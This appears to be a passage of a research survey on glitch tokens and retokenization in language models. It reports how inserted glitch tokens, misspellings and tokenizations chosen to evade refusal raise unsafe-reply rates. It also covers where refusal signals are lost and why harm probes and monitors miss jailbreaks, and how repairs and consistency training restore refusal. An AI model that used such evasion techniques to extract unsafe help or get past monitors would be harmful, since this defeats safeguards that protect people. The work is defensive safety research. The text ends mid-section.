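Estimates of how common glitch tokens are range from well under 1% of a vocabulary to about 20%, largely because researchers define them differently.

| Survey | Model | What counts as a glitch | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Many models | Signs of poor training, then failure to repeat | Typically 0.1 to 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Failure to repeat, one prompt | 20.1% |
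| Tang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Failure to repeat | 9.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Failure to repeat, spell or count | 17.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | Failure to repeat, spell or count | 11.9% |

The broader definitions almost certainly include tokens that the model understands. Li and colleagues count "wurden" as a glitch token because Llama 2 repeated it as "werden", but both are common forms of the same German verb. They also found that glitch tokens make up more than 2% of the text in three widely used chat datasets, which would be surprising if the models had hardly ever seen them. Wu and colleagues use a stricter definition than most, counting a token only if none of their three prompts gets the model to repeat it.

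The narrower counts are more relevant to recognizing harmful requests, because a model that miscounts the letters in a word may still interpret the word correctly.

Newer models still have glitch tokens. Willison (2025) describes tests in which DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models mistook the token "Nameeee" for emoji or a mathematical expression, and the table includes Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model.

### Removing leftover merge pieces

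LiteToken removes leftover tokens from a tokenizer without retraining the model. When the ordinary tokenizer produces one of these tokens, LiteToken undoes the merges that created it and merges the fragments again without the removed tokens. For example, the Qwen tokenizer splits "democratically" into "democr" and "atically". LiteToken breaks these into smaller pieces and reassembles them as "democratic" and "ally". It also prevents the model from writing the removed tokens.

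A typo can produce a leftover piece by stopping the merge that would normally absorb it. For instance, an extra letter near the start of "assembly" can leave the rare token "sembly". Sun and colleagues made 10,000 test questions by adding small typos that each produced a leftover piece. They compared how much these typos lowered the models' F1 scores, which here measure word overlap with the correct answers.

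| Model | Loss with original tokenizer | Loss with LiteToken | Score on misspelled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 1.78 points | 0.82 points | 79.66 to 80.16 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.98 points | 0.29 points | 83.12 to 83.30 |

LiteToken cut the loss from typos by more than half, but scores on misspelled questions rose by only 0.50 and 0.18 points. Judging by the figures, scores on clean questions fell by about half a point, which accounts for about half of the apparent improvement in the smaller model and most of it in the larger one. On other benchmarks, LiteToken usually lowered accuracy, by about one point at most. Leftover pieces therefore seem to explain only a small part of the damage that typos cause, at least in question answering.

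### Repairing a glitch token by splitting it

A model may recognize a word or name when it is split into several tokens but not when it is a single token. When Li and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3 about the game studio Nitrome, the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered correctly. When they removed the space from "The Nitrome", the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model's answer was about curry.

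GlitchPatch uses this difference. It is a form of retokenization that replaces a glitch token with other valid tokens that spell the same string. It chooses tokens that the model handles well, unlike an experiment that cuts words at random.

Tang and colleagues first tried a simpler repair, deleting the final BPE merge that creates each glitch token. This fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 40.7% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal tokens, leaving both models with more glitch tokens than before. For example, Qwen's tokenizer needs the glitch token "rastructure" to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Without that merge, "Infrastructure" became three tokens and the model no longer passed the tests on it. Undoing more merges didn't reliably help. In Llama, the share of glitch tokens fixed fell to 33.1% with two levels of merges undone and rose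 to 37.8% with three.

GlitchPatch avoids this damage by leaving the merges alone and replacing a glitch token only when it appears in the tokenizer's final output. For each glitch token g, it considers splits p made of normal tokens and scores the most promising ones on 12 questions:

$$U(g,p) = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{d}{8}$$

N_fix is the number of questions the model failed before the split but now passes, and N_reg is the number it passed before but now fails. The model originally passed m₊ questions, and d is the number of tokens the split adds, which is one less than the number of pieces. Suppose the model passed four questions with the glitch token, and splitting the token into three pieces fixes seven more. The score is 0.578 if the model still passes the original four, but 0.078 if it now fails one of them. GlitchPatch requires a score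 above 0.05 and correct answers to seven further questions. It stores the chosen split in a table and later just looks it up.

Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with three methods that change the model's internal workings, including GlitchCleaner (Fan, Li and Li, 2026).

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed, ten-model average |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | MLP activations | 24.6% |
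| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.4% |
| GlitchCleaner | A small trained addition to the model | 70.7% |
| GlitchPatch | The tokens the model receives | 85.1% |

GlitchPatch reduced the average share of glitch tokens in a vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. It broke no normal tokens because it is designed never to replace them. In the comparison, two rival methods, GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner, scored lower than the 50.06% and 86.88% their developers had reported on other models.

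GlitchPatch may have had an advantage because it chooses splits using the same kinds of task as the final test, though with different wording. But it also performed best on tasks it hadn't used for selection: answering questions about named entities, copying sentences and completing code. GlitchPatch raised average accuracy on these from 45.2% to 67.8%, compared with 57.9% for GlitchCleaner.

When GlitchPatch splits a token, the choice of pieces matters more than their size. Splitting into single characters or bytes fixed only 48 to 54% of glitch tokens in three models, even with no limit on length. Splitting can't repair some tokens at all. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens had no suitable alternative in the vocabulary.

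### Effects on unsafe replies

Until 2026, the link between glitch tokens and safety was mostly speculation. Land and Bartolo suggested that under-trained tokens might help someone get around a model's safeguards. Li and colleagues reported that one string of punctuation made a GPT-3 model insult the user, but a single insult is weak evidence of whether a model will refuse a harmful request.

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues inserted randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and had another model judge the replies. The average unsafe response rate was 23.4%, and it fell to 6.1% with GlitchPatch on requests with identical text. The rate fell from 30.9% to 9.2% in Mistral-7B, from 22.1% to 4.9% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 17.3% to 4.1% in Llama-3.1-70B.

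Because only the tokenization changed, the fall is good evidence that glitch tokens can make unsafe replies more likely. It doesn't show how much of the original 23.4% the glitch tokens caused, since the researchers did not test the same requests without an inserted token or with a normal token in its place. They also measured unsafe replies rather than refusals, so some of the improvement could come from replies that were harmless without being refusals.

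*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports a much larger effect. Across the models it tested, GlitchEdit reduced the average unsafe rate from 96.36% to 2.87%. The two studies' starting rates aren't comparable, because this one used methods designed to exploit glitch tokens, while the tokens in the GlitchPatch test were random.

Restoring recognition of a token doesn't fully account for the safety gains. GlitchCleaner fixed more glitch tokens than GlitchEdit but left a higher unsafe response rate (15.6% versus 8.8%). The inserted tokens were also random, so most were probably not the words that made the requests harmful. A glitch token may interfere with refusal even when the model can read the harmful part of the request. Measuring the harmfulness and refusal signals before and after the repair would help test this, but Tang and colleagues did not do so in the GlitchPatch study.

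Wolf and colleagues found the opposite effect on safety when they retokenized ordinary words for OLMo-2. Splitting these familiar tokens into unusual sequences made the model give more unsafe replies. Both methods leave the text unchanged and increase the number of tokens, but GlitchPatch replaces an unfamiliar token with pieces the model already handles well.

Poorly trained tokens might also contribute to the failures that Wolf and colleagues observed, because random retokenization can select any valid token in the vocabulary, including leftover merge pieces and glitch tokens. Repeating their experiment with only well-trained tokens would separate the effect of unusual sequences from the effect of poorly trained tokens.

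## Probes and activation edits: where the refusal signal is lost

A model that gives useful help with a fragmented harmful request must have recovered most of the request's meaning, so the failure probably occurs between that step and the start of the reply. Wolf and colleagues looked for this failure in the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B, before any of their retraining. They trained two probes on the residual stream at the last prompt token, just before the reply begins.

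The refusal probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The topic probe sorts harmful requests into six groups, including fraud, cybercrime, misinformation and a large miscellaneous group. The researchers fitted both probes on prompts in canonical tokens, then applied them unchanged to 63 other harmful requests. The scores below come from the last of the model's 32 layers.

| Tokenization of the request | Refusal probe: marked as harmful | Topic probe: correct topic |
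|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with matched depth | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Chosen to evade refusal | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the largest topic would be right 35% of the time.

The middle row controls for the amount of splitting. Tokenizations that evade refusal add many tokens, and that much splitting might disturb the model's internal state wherever the cuts fall. For each request, the researchers therefore made random retokenizations with as many added tokens as the chosen one. The refusal probe's score fell by 39.7 percentage points with random splits and by a further 28.6 points with chosen ones, so more than half of the total drop came from the amount of splitting rather than the choice of splits.

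The choice of splits made no measurable difference to the topic probe. Its scores under the two kinds of retokenization differ by one request out of 63, though a sample this small could hide a true difference of several points. Both kinds also made the topic harder to read, cutting the probe's margin over guessing by more than two-fifths.

A search for harmful replies tends to preserve the topic, because a model that has lost the topic can't give a relevant answer. To check whether the topic is simply harder to damage, Wolf and colleagues ran a second search for tokenizations that mislead the topic probe. It succeeded for 36 of the 49 requests whose topic the probe had identified correctly, and it needed fewer added tokens than the first. The refusal probe still marked 90.5% of the 63 requests as harmful. Retokenization can therefore damage either kind of information while largely preserving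 the other. These figures predate a correction to the evaluation code, and the researchers did not repeat this search afterwards.

### What a lower probe score means

All 63 test requests are harmful, so the refusal probe's score is the share it marks as harmful. That share depends on a threshold learned from ordinary prompts. If retokenization moves harmful and harmless prompts alike towards the harmless side, the score will fall even if the two groups remain well separated. Testing the probe on retokenized harmless prompts too and reporting an AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would avoid this problem.

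There is some sign of such a shift. With chosen tokenizations, OLMo-2 still replied safely to 60% of requests, but the probe classified only 31.7% as harmful. Unless the 63 test requests were unusual, the probe must have missed some requests that the model handled safely.

But a general shift doesn't explain everything. Among the chosen tokenizations, how far a prompt fell on the harmful or harmless side of the threshold predicted whether the model would reply unsafely, with an AUC of 0.85. The same measurement on the canonical tokenization was barely better than chance (AUC 0.51 to 0.53). The probe therefore picks up differences between fragmented prompts that matter for the model's behaviour. These AUCs also predate the code correction.

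The harmfulness information might also have moved to a direction that the probe doesn't measure. Wolf and colleagues argue against this because a newly fitted probe did no better on the untrained model. But they fitted the new probe on the model's canonical prompts, with the same train-test split. For the untrained model, this amounts to fitting the same probe twice, so the matching scores are no evidence against a change of direction. A probe fitted on retokenized harmful and harmless prompts would test this properly.

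The name "refusal probe" is partly an interpretation. The researchers trained the probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and the model refuses nearly all of the harmful ones when they are written in canonical tokens, so the probe could be detecting either harmfulness or refusal. The name is based on Zhao and colleagues' finding that vectors at the last prompt token cluster mainly by what the model is about to do.

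### Restoring refusal by adding a vector

Wolf and colleagues tested whether the missing signal causes the missing refusals by adding it back. They calculated a refusal direction at layer 16 as the difference between the mean activations for canonical harmful and harmless prompts. For the 80 chosen tokenizations that had led to unsafe replies, they added this vector from the last prompt position onwards, at about its usual strength for a harmful request.

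| Vector added | Replies that refused | Replies judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 80 of 80 |
| Random direction of the same length | none | 74 of 80 |
| Refusal direction | 63 of 80 (78.7%) | 4 of 80 |

The result with the random direction shows that disturbing the model's activations is not enough to restore refusal. With the refusal direction, 13 replies were neither unsafe nor recognized as refusals. Some may have been refusals in unusual words, which the researchers would have missed because they searched for set phrases near the start of each reply.

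The later steps that turn a refusal signal into a refusal therefore still work when the prompt is fragmented, but an earlier step that should produce the signal fails.

The added vector can make the model refuse almost anything, so this experiment doesn't show that the model still detects the harm. In an earlier run with the uncorrected code, the vector restored refusal for 15.0% of fragmented harmful requests at half the normal strength, 76.1% at normal strength and all of them at double strength. At normal strength, it also made the model refuse 55.0% of harmless prompts, only about 21 percentage points below the rate for the fragmented harmful requests.

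That difference might come from a remaining harmfulness signal or from other differences between the two sets of prompts. Adding smaller amounts of the vector to fragmented harmful and harmless prompts on matching topics would help distinguish these explanations. If the harmful prompts led to refusal with less of the vector than the harmless ones, some harmfulness signal would still be present.

### Where the disruption appears in the network

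Li and colleagues used activation patching on the five models they had tested with character edits, and located the disrupted signal in roughly the last 30% of layers, or about the last ten layers of a 32-layer model. By contrast, models reconstruct most split words in their early layers, as described above.

Weng and colleagues found that, after post-training, most of the refusal signal for harmful prompts comes from the last quarter of the layers. A signal missing there doesn't necessarily mean that fragmentation damages those layers. If fragmentation stopped the model from detecting harm at layer 10, the refusal signal would still be missing mainly from the late layers. Copying a late activation from a normal run also brings along the results of all the earlier processing, so patching can show where the model carries the signal without showing where the failure began.

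The safety-related words that Li and colleagues edited come before the last prompt position, so attention has to carry any information about them to that position. The failure could happen at the words, during this transfer, or when late layers respond to the transferred information.

Measurements by Wolf and colleagues give a rough idea of how the disruption develops from layer to layer in OLMo-2. They compared the residual vectors h for the retokenized prompt t and its canonical version t_c at the last prompt position:

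$$D^{\ell} = \frac{\|h^{\ell}(t) - h^{\ell}(t_c)\|^2}{\|h^{\ell}(t_c)\|^2}$$

A value of 0 means that the vectors at layer ℓ are identical. The researchers averaged D over 200 harmful or 200 harmless prompts.

| Prompts and tokenization | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, random | 0.358 | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.346 |
| Harmful, random | 0.413 | 0.664 | 0.546 | 0.454 |
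| Harmful, chosen to evade refusal | 0.391 | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.583 |

At layer 8, retokenization has a similar effect on all three groups. By layer 16, it has moved the harmful prompts about twice as far as the harmless ones. The chosen tokenizations differ clearly from random ones only at layer 24, which fits the late location Li and colleagues found. Retokenization depth is unlikely to explain this difference, since the random retokenizations were probably deeper on average than the chosen ones.

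Harmful prompts may be displaced more than harmless ones because, in their canonical form, they carry a strong refusal signal that harmless prompts lack and that can be lost. The larger displacement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model understands them less well. Measuring how much of the displacement lies along the refusal direction would help distinguish the loss of this signal from other changes, which distance alone can't do.

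### A boundary in the middle layers

Aswal and Jaiswal found a sharper change with depth in Llama-3-8B. For each layer, they trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless English prompts. They then tested each probe, without further training, on prompts rewritten in their mixture of Hindi, English and sound-based misspellings. Each probe's input was the average of the vectors at every position in the prompt.

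On English prompts, accuracy was about 99% at every layer. On rewritten prompts, it varied with depth:

| Part of the model | Accuracy on rewritten prompts |
|---|---|
| Input embeddings | about 50% |
| Layers 7 to 17 | up to about 99% |
| Layers 24 to 32 | about 50% |

The low starting accuracy makes sense because the embeddings represent only individual tokens, and the rewritten prompts contain different tokens. The model represents both versions similarly enough for the English probe to work in the middle layers, but not after layer 17.

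The researchers then kept layers 0 to 17 fixed and retrained only the later layers to respond to rewritten prompts as they do to English ones. On a set of 521 automatically rewritten harmful prompts, the unsafe response rate fell from 46% to 22%. This suggests that the middle layers held enough information to support refusal in many cases where the original model didn't refuse. But some of the improvement could come from the model learning to refuse unusual text in general.

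The collapse in probe accuracy is harder to interpret. An accuracy of 50% on two equally common classes can mean that the classes overlap completely, or that the probe puts every prompt in the same class because the rewritten text has shifted all their scores past its threshold. In the second case, harmful and harmless prompts could still be easy to tell apart at layer 30 with a different threshold. An AUC would distinguish the two cases here too.

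The high accuracy on English prompts may also reflect differences in subject and style rather than harmfulness, because the harmful prompts came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions. At the embedding layer, a probe's input contains little more than which tokens are in the prompt, yet the probe already separates the English prompts almost perfectly. The signal that carries over to the rewritten prompts in the middle layers may therefore be partly about topic. Harmless prompts about the same sensitive topics would make a stronger test.

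Language mixing alone raised Llama's unsafe response rate from 6% to 34%, and adding misspellings raised it to 63%. But the layer-by-layer test compared plain English with prompts that contained both changes, so it can't show whether misspelling or language mixing causes the break after layer 17.

In a separate analysis, Aswal and Jaiswal estimated how much each input token contributed to a safe reply. In the plain English prompts, the sensitive words contributed a lot, and some still did at layer 16. The fragments of the misspelled words contributed much less. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that the damage comes from edits to safety-related words. However, Aswal and Jaiswal used a small set of prompts, chosen because the misspelled versions often got unsafe replies. Their analysis also traces only what supports a refusal, so it can't establish whether the model recognized the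 harm and failed to act on it.

### Misses at the last token

A probe at the last prompt token can miss harmful content that is detectable at earlier tokens. Doda (2026) studied this in *Before the Last Token*, using probes trained on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. The test set placed harmful requests, with their words intact, inside jailbreak templates such as role-play instructions.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-3-7B |
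|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |

The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set of safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones. The high false alarm rates mean that lowering the threshold to catch more jailbreaks would also flag more safe prompts.

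For 279 of the missed jailbreaks, Doda could locate the original request inside the longer prompt. The same probe flagged all 279 when applied to the vectors at the request's own tokens. This is limited evidence that the model had registered the harm earlier, because the probe also gives high scores to individual tokens in safe text. When each prompt was judged by its highest score at any position, the probe flagged every jailbreak and every harmless XSTest prompt. In Llama, the harmless prompts' scores averaged 0.229 at the last token, but their highest scores averaged 0.998.

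A more careful method looks at how the vectors change over the course of the user's message. Doda fitted one statistical model to sequences of vectors from ordinary harmful prompts and another to sequences from harmless ones. The score for a new sequence z of length T is

$$s(z_{1:T}) = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{harm}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{benign}}(z_{1:T})\Big]$$

A positive score means the sequence is more typical of harmful prompts. This method caught 90 to 94% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes missed and flagged only 6 to 15% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The sequence still contained the information, even though the original probes couldn't detect it at the last position.

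Larger probes did not reliably help. Doda found that the average missed jailbreak differed from ordinary harmless prompts at the last token, but only 2.4 to 3.5% of that difference (measured as squared length) lay in directions the probe could respond to. A probe trained on plain prompts can therefore miss information in the vector it reads.

The refusal probe of Wolf and colleagues has the same basic design, so its low scores on fragmented requests don't prove that the model has lost all information about harm. But Doda's positive result may not carry over to fragmented requests, because a jailbreak template leaves the harmful words intact, while retokenization can change the tokens used to detect them.

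### The harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction

Wolf and colleagues read their probes at the position where models mainly represent refusal. To find out whether a fragmented request still produces a harmfulness signal, researchers would have to look at the end of the user's instruction. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, looked there in 15 open models, using 38 probes and similar measures. They tested reworded prompts, some of them misspelled, but no retokenized text.

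They treat the score s that a monitor based on model m gives to a prompt x as a mixture:

$$s_m(x) = a_m J_m(x) + b_m P_m(x) + \varepsilon$$

J is the model's judgment of whether the request is harmful, P is its plan to refuse, a and b are their weights, and ε is the remainder. A high score could come from either J or P, because models normally refuse requests they judge harmful.

To separate the two, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, let π_AB be the chance that A's score is higher for a prompt A refused than for one A answered, counting only prompts on which the models disagree. The statistic is

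$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

Suppose both models have the same harm score, and π_AB is 0.7. On these prompts, B refused exactly what A answered, so π_BA must be 0.3 and Π is 0. If each score instead follows its own model's decisions, π_AB and π_BA can both exceed 0.5 and Π will be positive.

They first applied this test to Latent Guard, a monitor built by Zhao and colleagues that compares a prompt's vectors with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. Π was 0.04 for vectors read at the end of the instruction and 0.23 for those read at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.45 for the model's own probability of starting with refusal words. These results support the separation that Zhao and colleagues reported and extend it to more models. At the end of the prompt, the link to the model's decision became noticeable only about 40 to 50% of the way through the layers.

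The amount of training data also affects what a probe at the end of the prompt measures. On the reworded prompts, Π for a linear probe fell from 0.25 with 100 training examples per class to 0.12 with 2,000. Wolf and colleagues fitted their refusal probe on fewer than 140 harmful requests, so that probe may well reflect the model's decision as much as the request's harmfulness.

### Harmfulness readings on misspelled requests

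Mishra and colleagues tested how well the harmfulness reading holds up when the wording changes. One group of 662 harmful prompts had surface changes, including misspellings, slang, dialect and technical terms. These changes lowered the AUC for Latent Guard at the end of the instruction by 0.08 with 100 training examples per class and by only 0.02 with 2,000. Adding a persuasive justification to a request lowered the AUC by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model.

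The harmfulness signal therefore seems to survive most surface changes fairly well. This is the closest available evidence on fragmented requests, but it's indirect, because the result is an average over several kinds of rewording, and slang or technical terms don't necessarily split familiar words into unusual pieces. A large loss on misspelled prompts might not show in the average.

A model can answer a misspelled request even when the signal is present. In one case, Llama-3-8B received a heavily misspelled request for an article falsely reporting that scientists had predicted a major earthquake in Tokyo. It began to write the article, so it had evidently identified the topic. Latent Guard flagged the request at the end of the instruction and at the end of the prompt, which means the model's internal state at both positions resembled its state for harmful requests.

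This case fits the explanation that models detect the harm but don't refuse. It doesn't show how common the pattern is, because the researchers drew it from prompts that the model had answered and that Latent Guard had flagged at the end of the prompt. It also complicates the simple version of that explanation, in which the refusal signal should be weak just before the reply.

It is also unclear what the signal at the end of the instruction represents. In all 15 models, Latent Guard did worse at this position than a classifier that scores the words and two-word phrases in a prompt without using the model's activations. The median AUC was 0.62 for Latent Guard and 0.75 for the word-based classifier, which had more training examples. Linear probes trained on the same examples as the word-based classifier reached 0.81, about the same as classifiers based on standard sentence embeddings.

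The harmfulness signal can also respond to a single alarming word. One harmless prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it normally, but Latent Guard flagged it at the end of the instruction. If the signal depends heavily on such words, fragmenting them could weaken it directly. The small average loss from surface changes suggests that the signal doesn't depend only on their exact spelling.

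A successful probe is limited evidence about the model, because a separate classifier might find the same information in the text alone. Nearly perfect results on ordinary prompts add little to that evidence, since every activation monitor that Mishra and colleagues tested reached an AUC of at least 0.998 on prompts similar to its training data.

### Probes as a safety net

If models still represent the harm in requests they fail to refuse, a monitor could use that signal to catch those requests. Mishra and colleagues compared Latent Guard with each model's refusals on all the reworded prompts. They set Latent Guard's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

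| What flags the prompt | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard at the end of the instruction | 23% |
| Latent Guard at the end of the prompt | 44% |

The reading at the end of the instruction is mostly independent of the model's decision, but it catches fewer harmful prompts than the model refuses. The reading at the end of the prompt catches more, but it largely follows the decision it is supposed to check. Much of its advantage also arises because the researchers counted refusals by matching set phrases. In a check of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals in different words.

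The models refused 65% of the prompts with surface changes, while most of the probes at the end of the instruction caught between 30% and 62%. Using such a probe as a monitor would probably add little on misspelled requests if it had to keep to the same number of false alarms.

### Testing for harmfulness in retokenized requests

The results for OLMo-2 could mean either that the harmfulness signal is weakened or that it is strong but fails to produce a refusal signal. Either problem would lower the refusal probe's score at the end of the prompt, and adding the refusal direction would restore refusals.

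Reading a harmfulness probe at the last token of retokenized instructions would help show whether the model fails to recognize harm or recognizes it but doesn't refuse. Retokenization can split the instruction's last word, though, and the probe might then fail only because it is reading the vector of an unfamiliar fragment. Keeping the last word whole would avoid this, and harmless requests retokenized to the same depth would show whether the splitting itself shifts the scores. The important comparison is between requests that the model refuses and those it answers. If their harmfulness scores are similar but their refusal scores differ, the model is probably losing the signal between the last instruction token and the position where refusal is read.

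Researchers could also adapt Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task by asking the model whether a retokenized request could cause harm. A model that outputs a correct yes but still complies when given the request directly would have recognized the harm without acting on it. The question might prompt the model to look for harm, though, so a yes would show that the model can recognize the harm, but not necessarily that it does so when given only the request.

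## Training experiments: teaching models to respond alike to every tokenization

Models may answer fragmented harmful requests because safety training never covered them. The main evidence is that Li and colleagues found no intentionally fragmented prompts among 30,000 public alignment examples. This evidence is circumstantial, since the same datasets probably lack many other kinds of unusual text, and unusual text sometimes makes models refuse more often. Training experiments test the explanation directly, because if it is correct, adding fragmented harmful requests to the training data should restore refusal.

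### Random splitting during training

The simplest approach is to split tokens at random throughout the training text. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) starts from the canonical tokens, picks one at random and replaces it with two vocabulary entries that spell the same string. The number of times it repeats this step is a set fraction of the text's token count, 10% by default. With the toy tokenizer described earlier, "table" can only become "ta" and "ble" in the first step, and a later step may split either piece again.

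The researchers wanted to teach models spelling, because when "book" and "cook" are single tokens, the input doesn't show that they differ by one letter. They pretrained small models of 50 million parameters, then fine-tuned them on questions about the letters in words. The model pretrained with random splits soon answered nearly all the questions correctly, while the model pretrained on canonical tokens did not. Adding 2,000 training steps with random splits after 30,000 ordinary steps also worked.

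Random splitting also made the model less sensitive to tokenization. Sims and colleagues gave six tokenizations of "The chef sighed and put the" to a model trained with StochasTok and to an ordinary model. The StochasTok model continued five of them with "dish on the table", while the ordinary model's continuations ranged from "knife in his mouth" to "words". The internal representations of different tokenizations of the same word also grew more similar from layer to layer in the StochasTok model, but not in the ordinary model. The researchers did not test refusal.

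Steger and colleagues tested robustness more systematically by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of word game. When fine-tuned on canonical tokens, the model scored 94.0% on canonical questions and 29.8 points lower on random retokenizations. Fine-tuning with StochasTok reduced this gap to 11.7 points at the 10% splitting rate and to 0.5 points at 50%.

StochasTok can't produce every valid tokenization, because each step splits a token into exactly two vocabulary entries. If a vocabulary contains "revolution", "re", "vol" and "ution", but neither "revol" nor "volution", StochasTok can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because the first split would have to produce one of the missing entries. Steger and colleagues therefore built samplers that can produce every tokenization with a given number of splits.

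The difference matters most for tokenizations chosen to cause errors. These reduced the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on canonical tokenizations from 94% to 6.1%, while a model fine-tuned with one of the new samplers was still 69.6% accurate. In a follow-up experiment, the improvement came from the wider range of tokenizations, and sampling them more evenly added little.

Even without training, a model can adapt slightly to unusual tokens. When Steger and colleagues retokenized the ten solved examples in an 8-billion-parameter model's prompt, the number of points it lost on the word game fell from 11.5 to 5.7. But all their tests used question answering, and splitting words may help with a game about letters for reasons that don't apply to refusal.

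### The cost of predicting retokenized text

StochasTok changes the tokens that a model learns to predict as well as those it reads. Wolf and colleagues prove that this imposes an unavoidable cost. Because a token sequence t determines its text x, the factorization introduced earlier gives

$$-\log P(t) = -\log P(x) - \log P(t \mid x)$$

If the training program draws tokenizations from a distribution q(t | x), the average loss is

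$$\mathbb{E}[-\log P(T)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log P(X)] + \mathbb{E}[H(q(\cdot \mid X))] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot \mid X)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid X))]$$

The first term is the loss on the text itself. H, the entropy of the tokenizer's choice, measures how unpredictable that choice is. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for the tokenizations are from the tokenizer's, and is zero when they match.

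The entropy term doesn't depend on the model, so training can't reduce it. If a word has four equally likely segmentations, the term is log 4, or about 1.39 nats. Even a model that predicts the next word with certainty can't predict which of the four segmentations will appear. With canonical tokenization, each word has only one segmentation, so the term is zero.

To minimize this loss, a model must also reproduce the tokenizer's random choices, which means writing non-canonical tokens itself. Wolf and colleagues observed this when they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B with StochasTok on both instructions and replies:

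| Splitting rate | Unsafe response rate under chosen retokenization | Non-canonical tokens in the model's own output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 37.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 20.5% | 5.9% |
| 1.7 | 11.5% | 83.7% |
| 2.7 | 8.0% | 92.3% |
| 5.5 | 4.5% | 42.2% |

Heavier splitting made the model much safer, but its own output became mostly non-canonical at rates of 1.7 and 2.7. The proof explains why the last column rises, but not why it falls again at the heaviest setting.

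Steger and colleagues measured another drawback of training with random splits by pretraining a 50-million-parameter model that way. On canonical text, its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was 53.1, compared with 29.8 for a model trained on canonical tokens, which is an extra loss of about 0.58 nats per token. On text with one split for every two tokens, its perplexity was 30.3, compared with 474.7 for the model trained on canonical tokens.

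### Retokenizing only the prompt

Steger and colleagues suggested avoiding these costs in fine-tuning by retokenizing the input and keeping the target canonical. Wolf and colleagues prove that this leaves the best achievable loss unchanged. Let Z be a prompt, t^Z a random tokenization of it, and X a reply with canonical tokens t_c(X). If μ is the true distribution of prompts and replies, then

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log P(t_c(X) \mid t^Z)] = H_\mu(X \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\mu(\cdot \mid Z)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid t^Z))] + \mathbb{E}[-\log P(t_c(X) \mid X, t^Z)]$$

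The first term is the uncertainty about the reply that remains once the prompt is known. The other two terms are zero for a model that always writes in canonical tokens and gives every reply its true probability however the prompt is tokenized. The minimum loss is therefore the first term alone, as in ordinary training. The tokenizer adds no entropy term because the random splits depend only on the prompt's text and give no further information about the reply.

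In principle, a model can therefore learn to treat all tokenizations of a prompt alike without losing anything. But the proof concerns the best possible model, and doesn't guarantee that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning will produce it or preserve the model's other abilities.

### How consistency training works

Wolf and colleagues do this with consistency training, which uses two copies of a model. The reference copy stays frozen and receives each prompt in canonical tokens. The student copy receives the same prompt in other tokenizations and learns to respond as the reference does. The researchers don't need to write example answers or label prompts as harmful, because the reference already refuses nearly all harmful requests in canonical tokens.

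For each prompt, they sample eight retokenizations and measure how far the student's response to each departs from the reference's response to the canonical version. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{d_0 + d_{(1)} + d_{(2)}}{3}$$

where d₍₁₎ and d₍₂₎ are the two largest departures. The term d₀ is the student's departure on the canonical prompt itself, and including it helps preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. Using only the two worst retokenizations saves computation, and it made no detectable difference to robustness.

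The researchers defined the departure d in several ways. In output matching, the reference first writes a reply y of up to 128 tokens. Both copies then predict each token of that reply, and the training penalizes differences between their predictions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t_c, t_i) = \sum_{j}\sum_{v} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid t_c, y_{<j})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid t_c, y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid t_i, y_{<j})}$$

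Here v runs over the vocabulary, j runs over positions in the reply, and π_ref and π_θ are the predictions of the reference and the student. A version that takes less compute scores only the tokens that the reference generated.

In representation matching, the training compares residual vectors:

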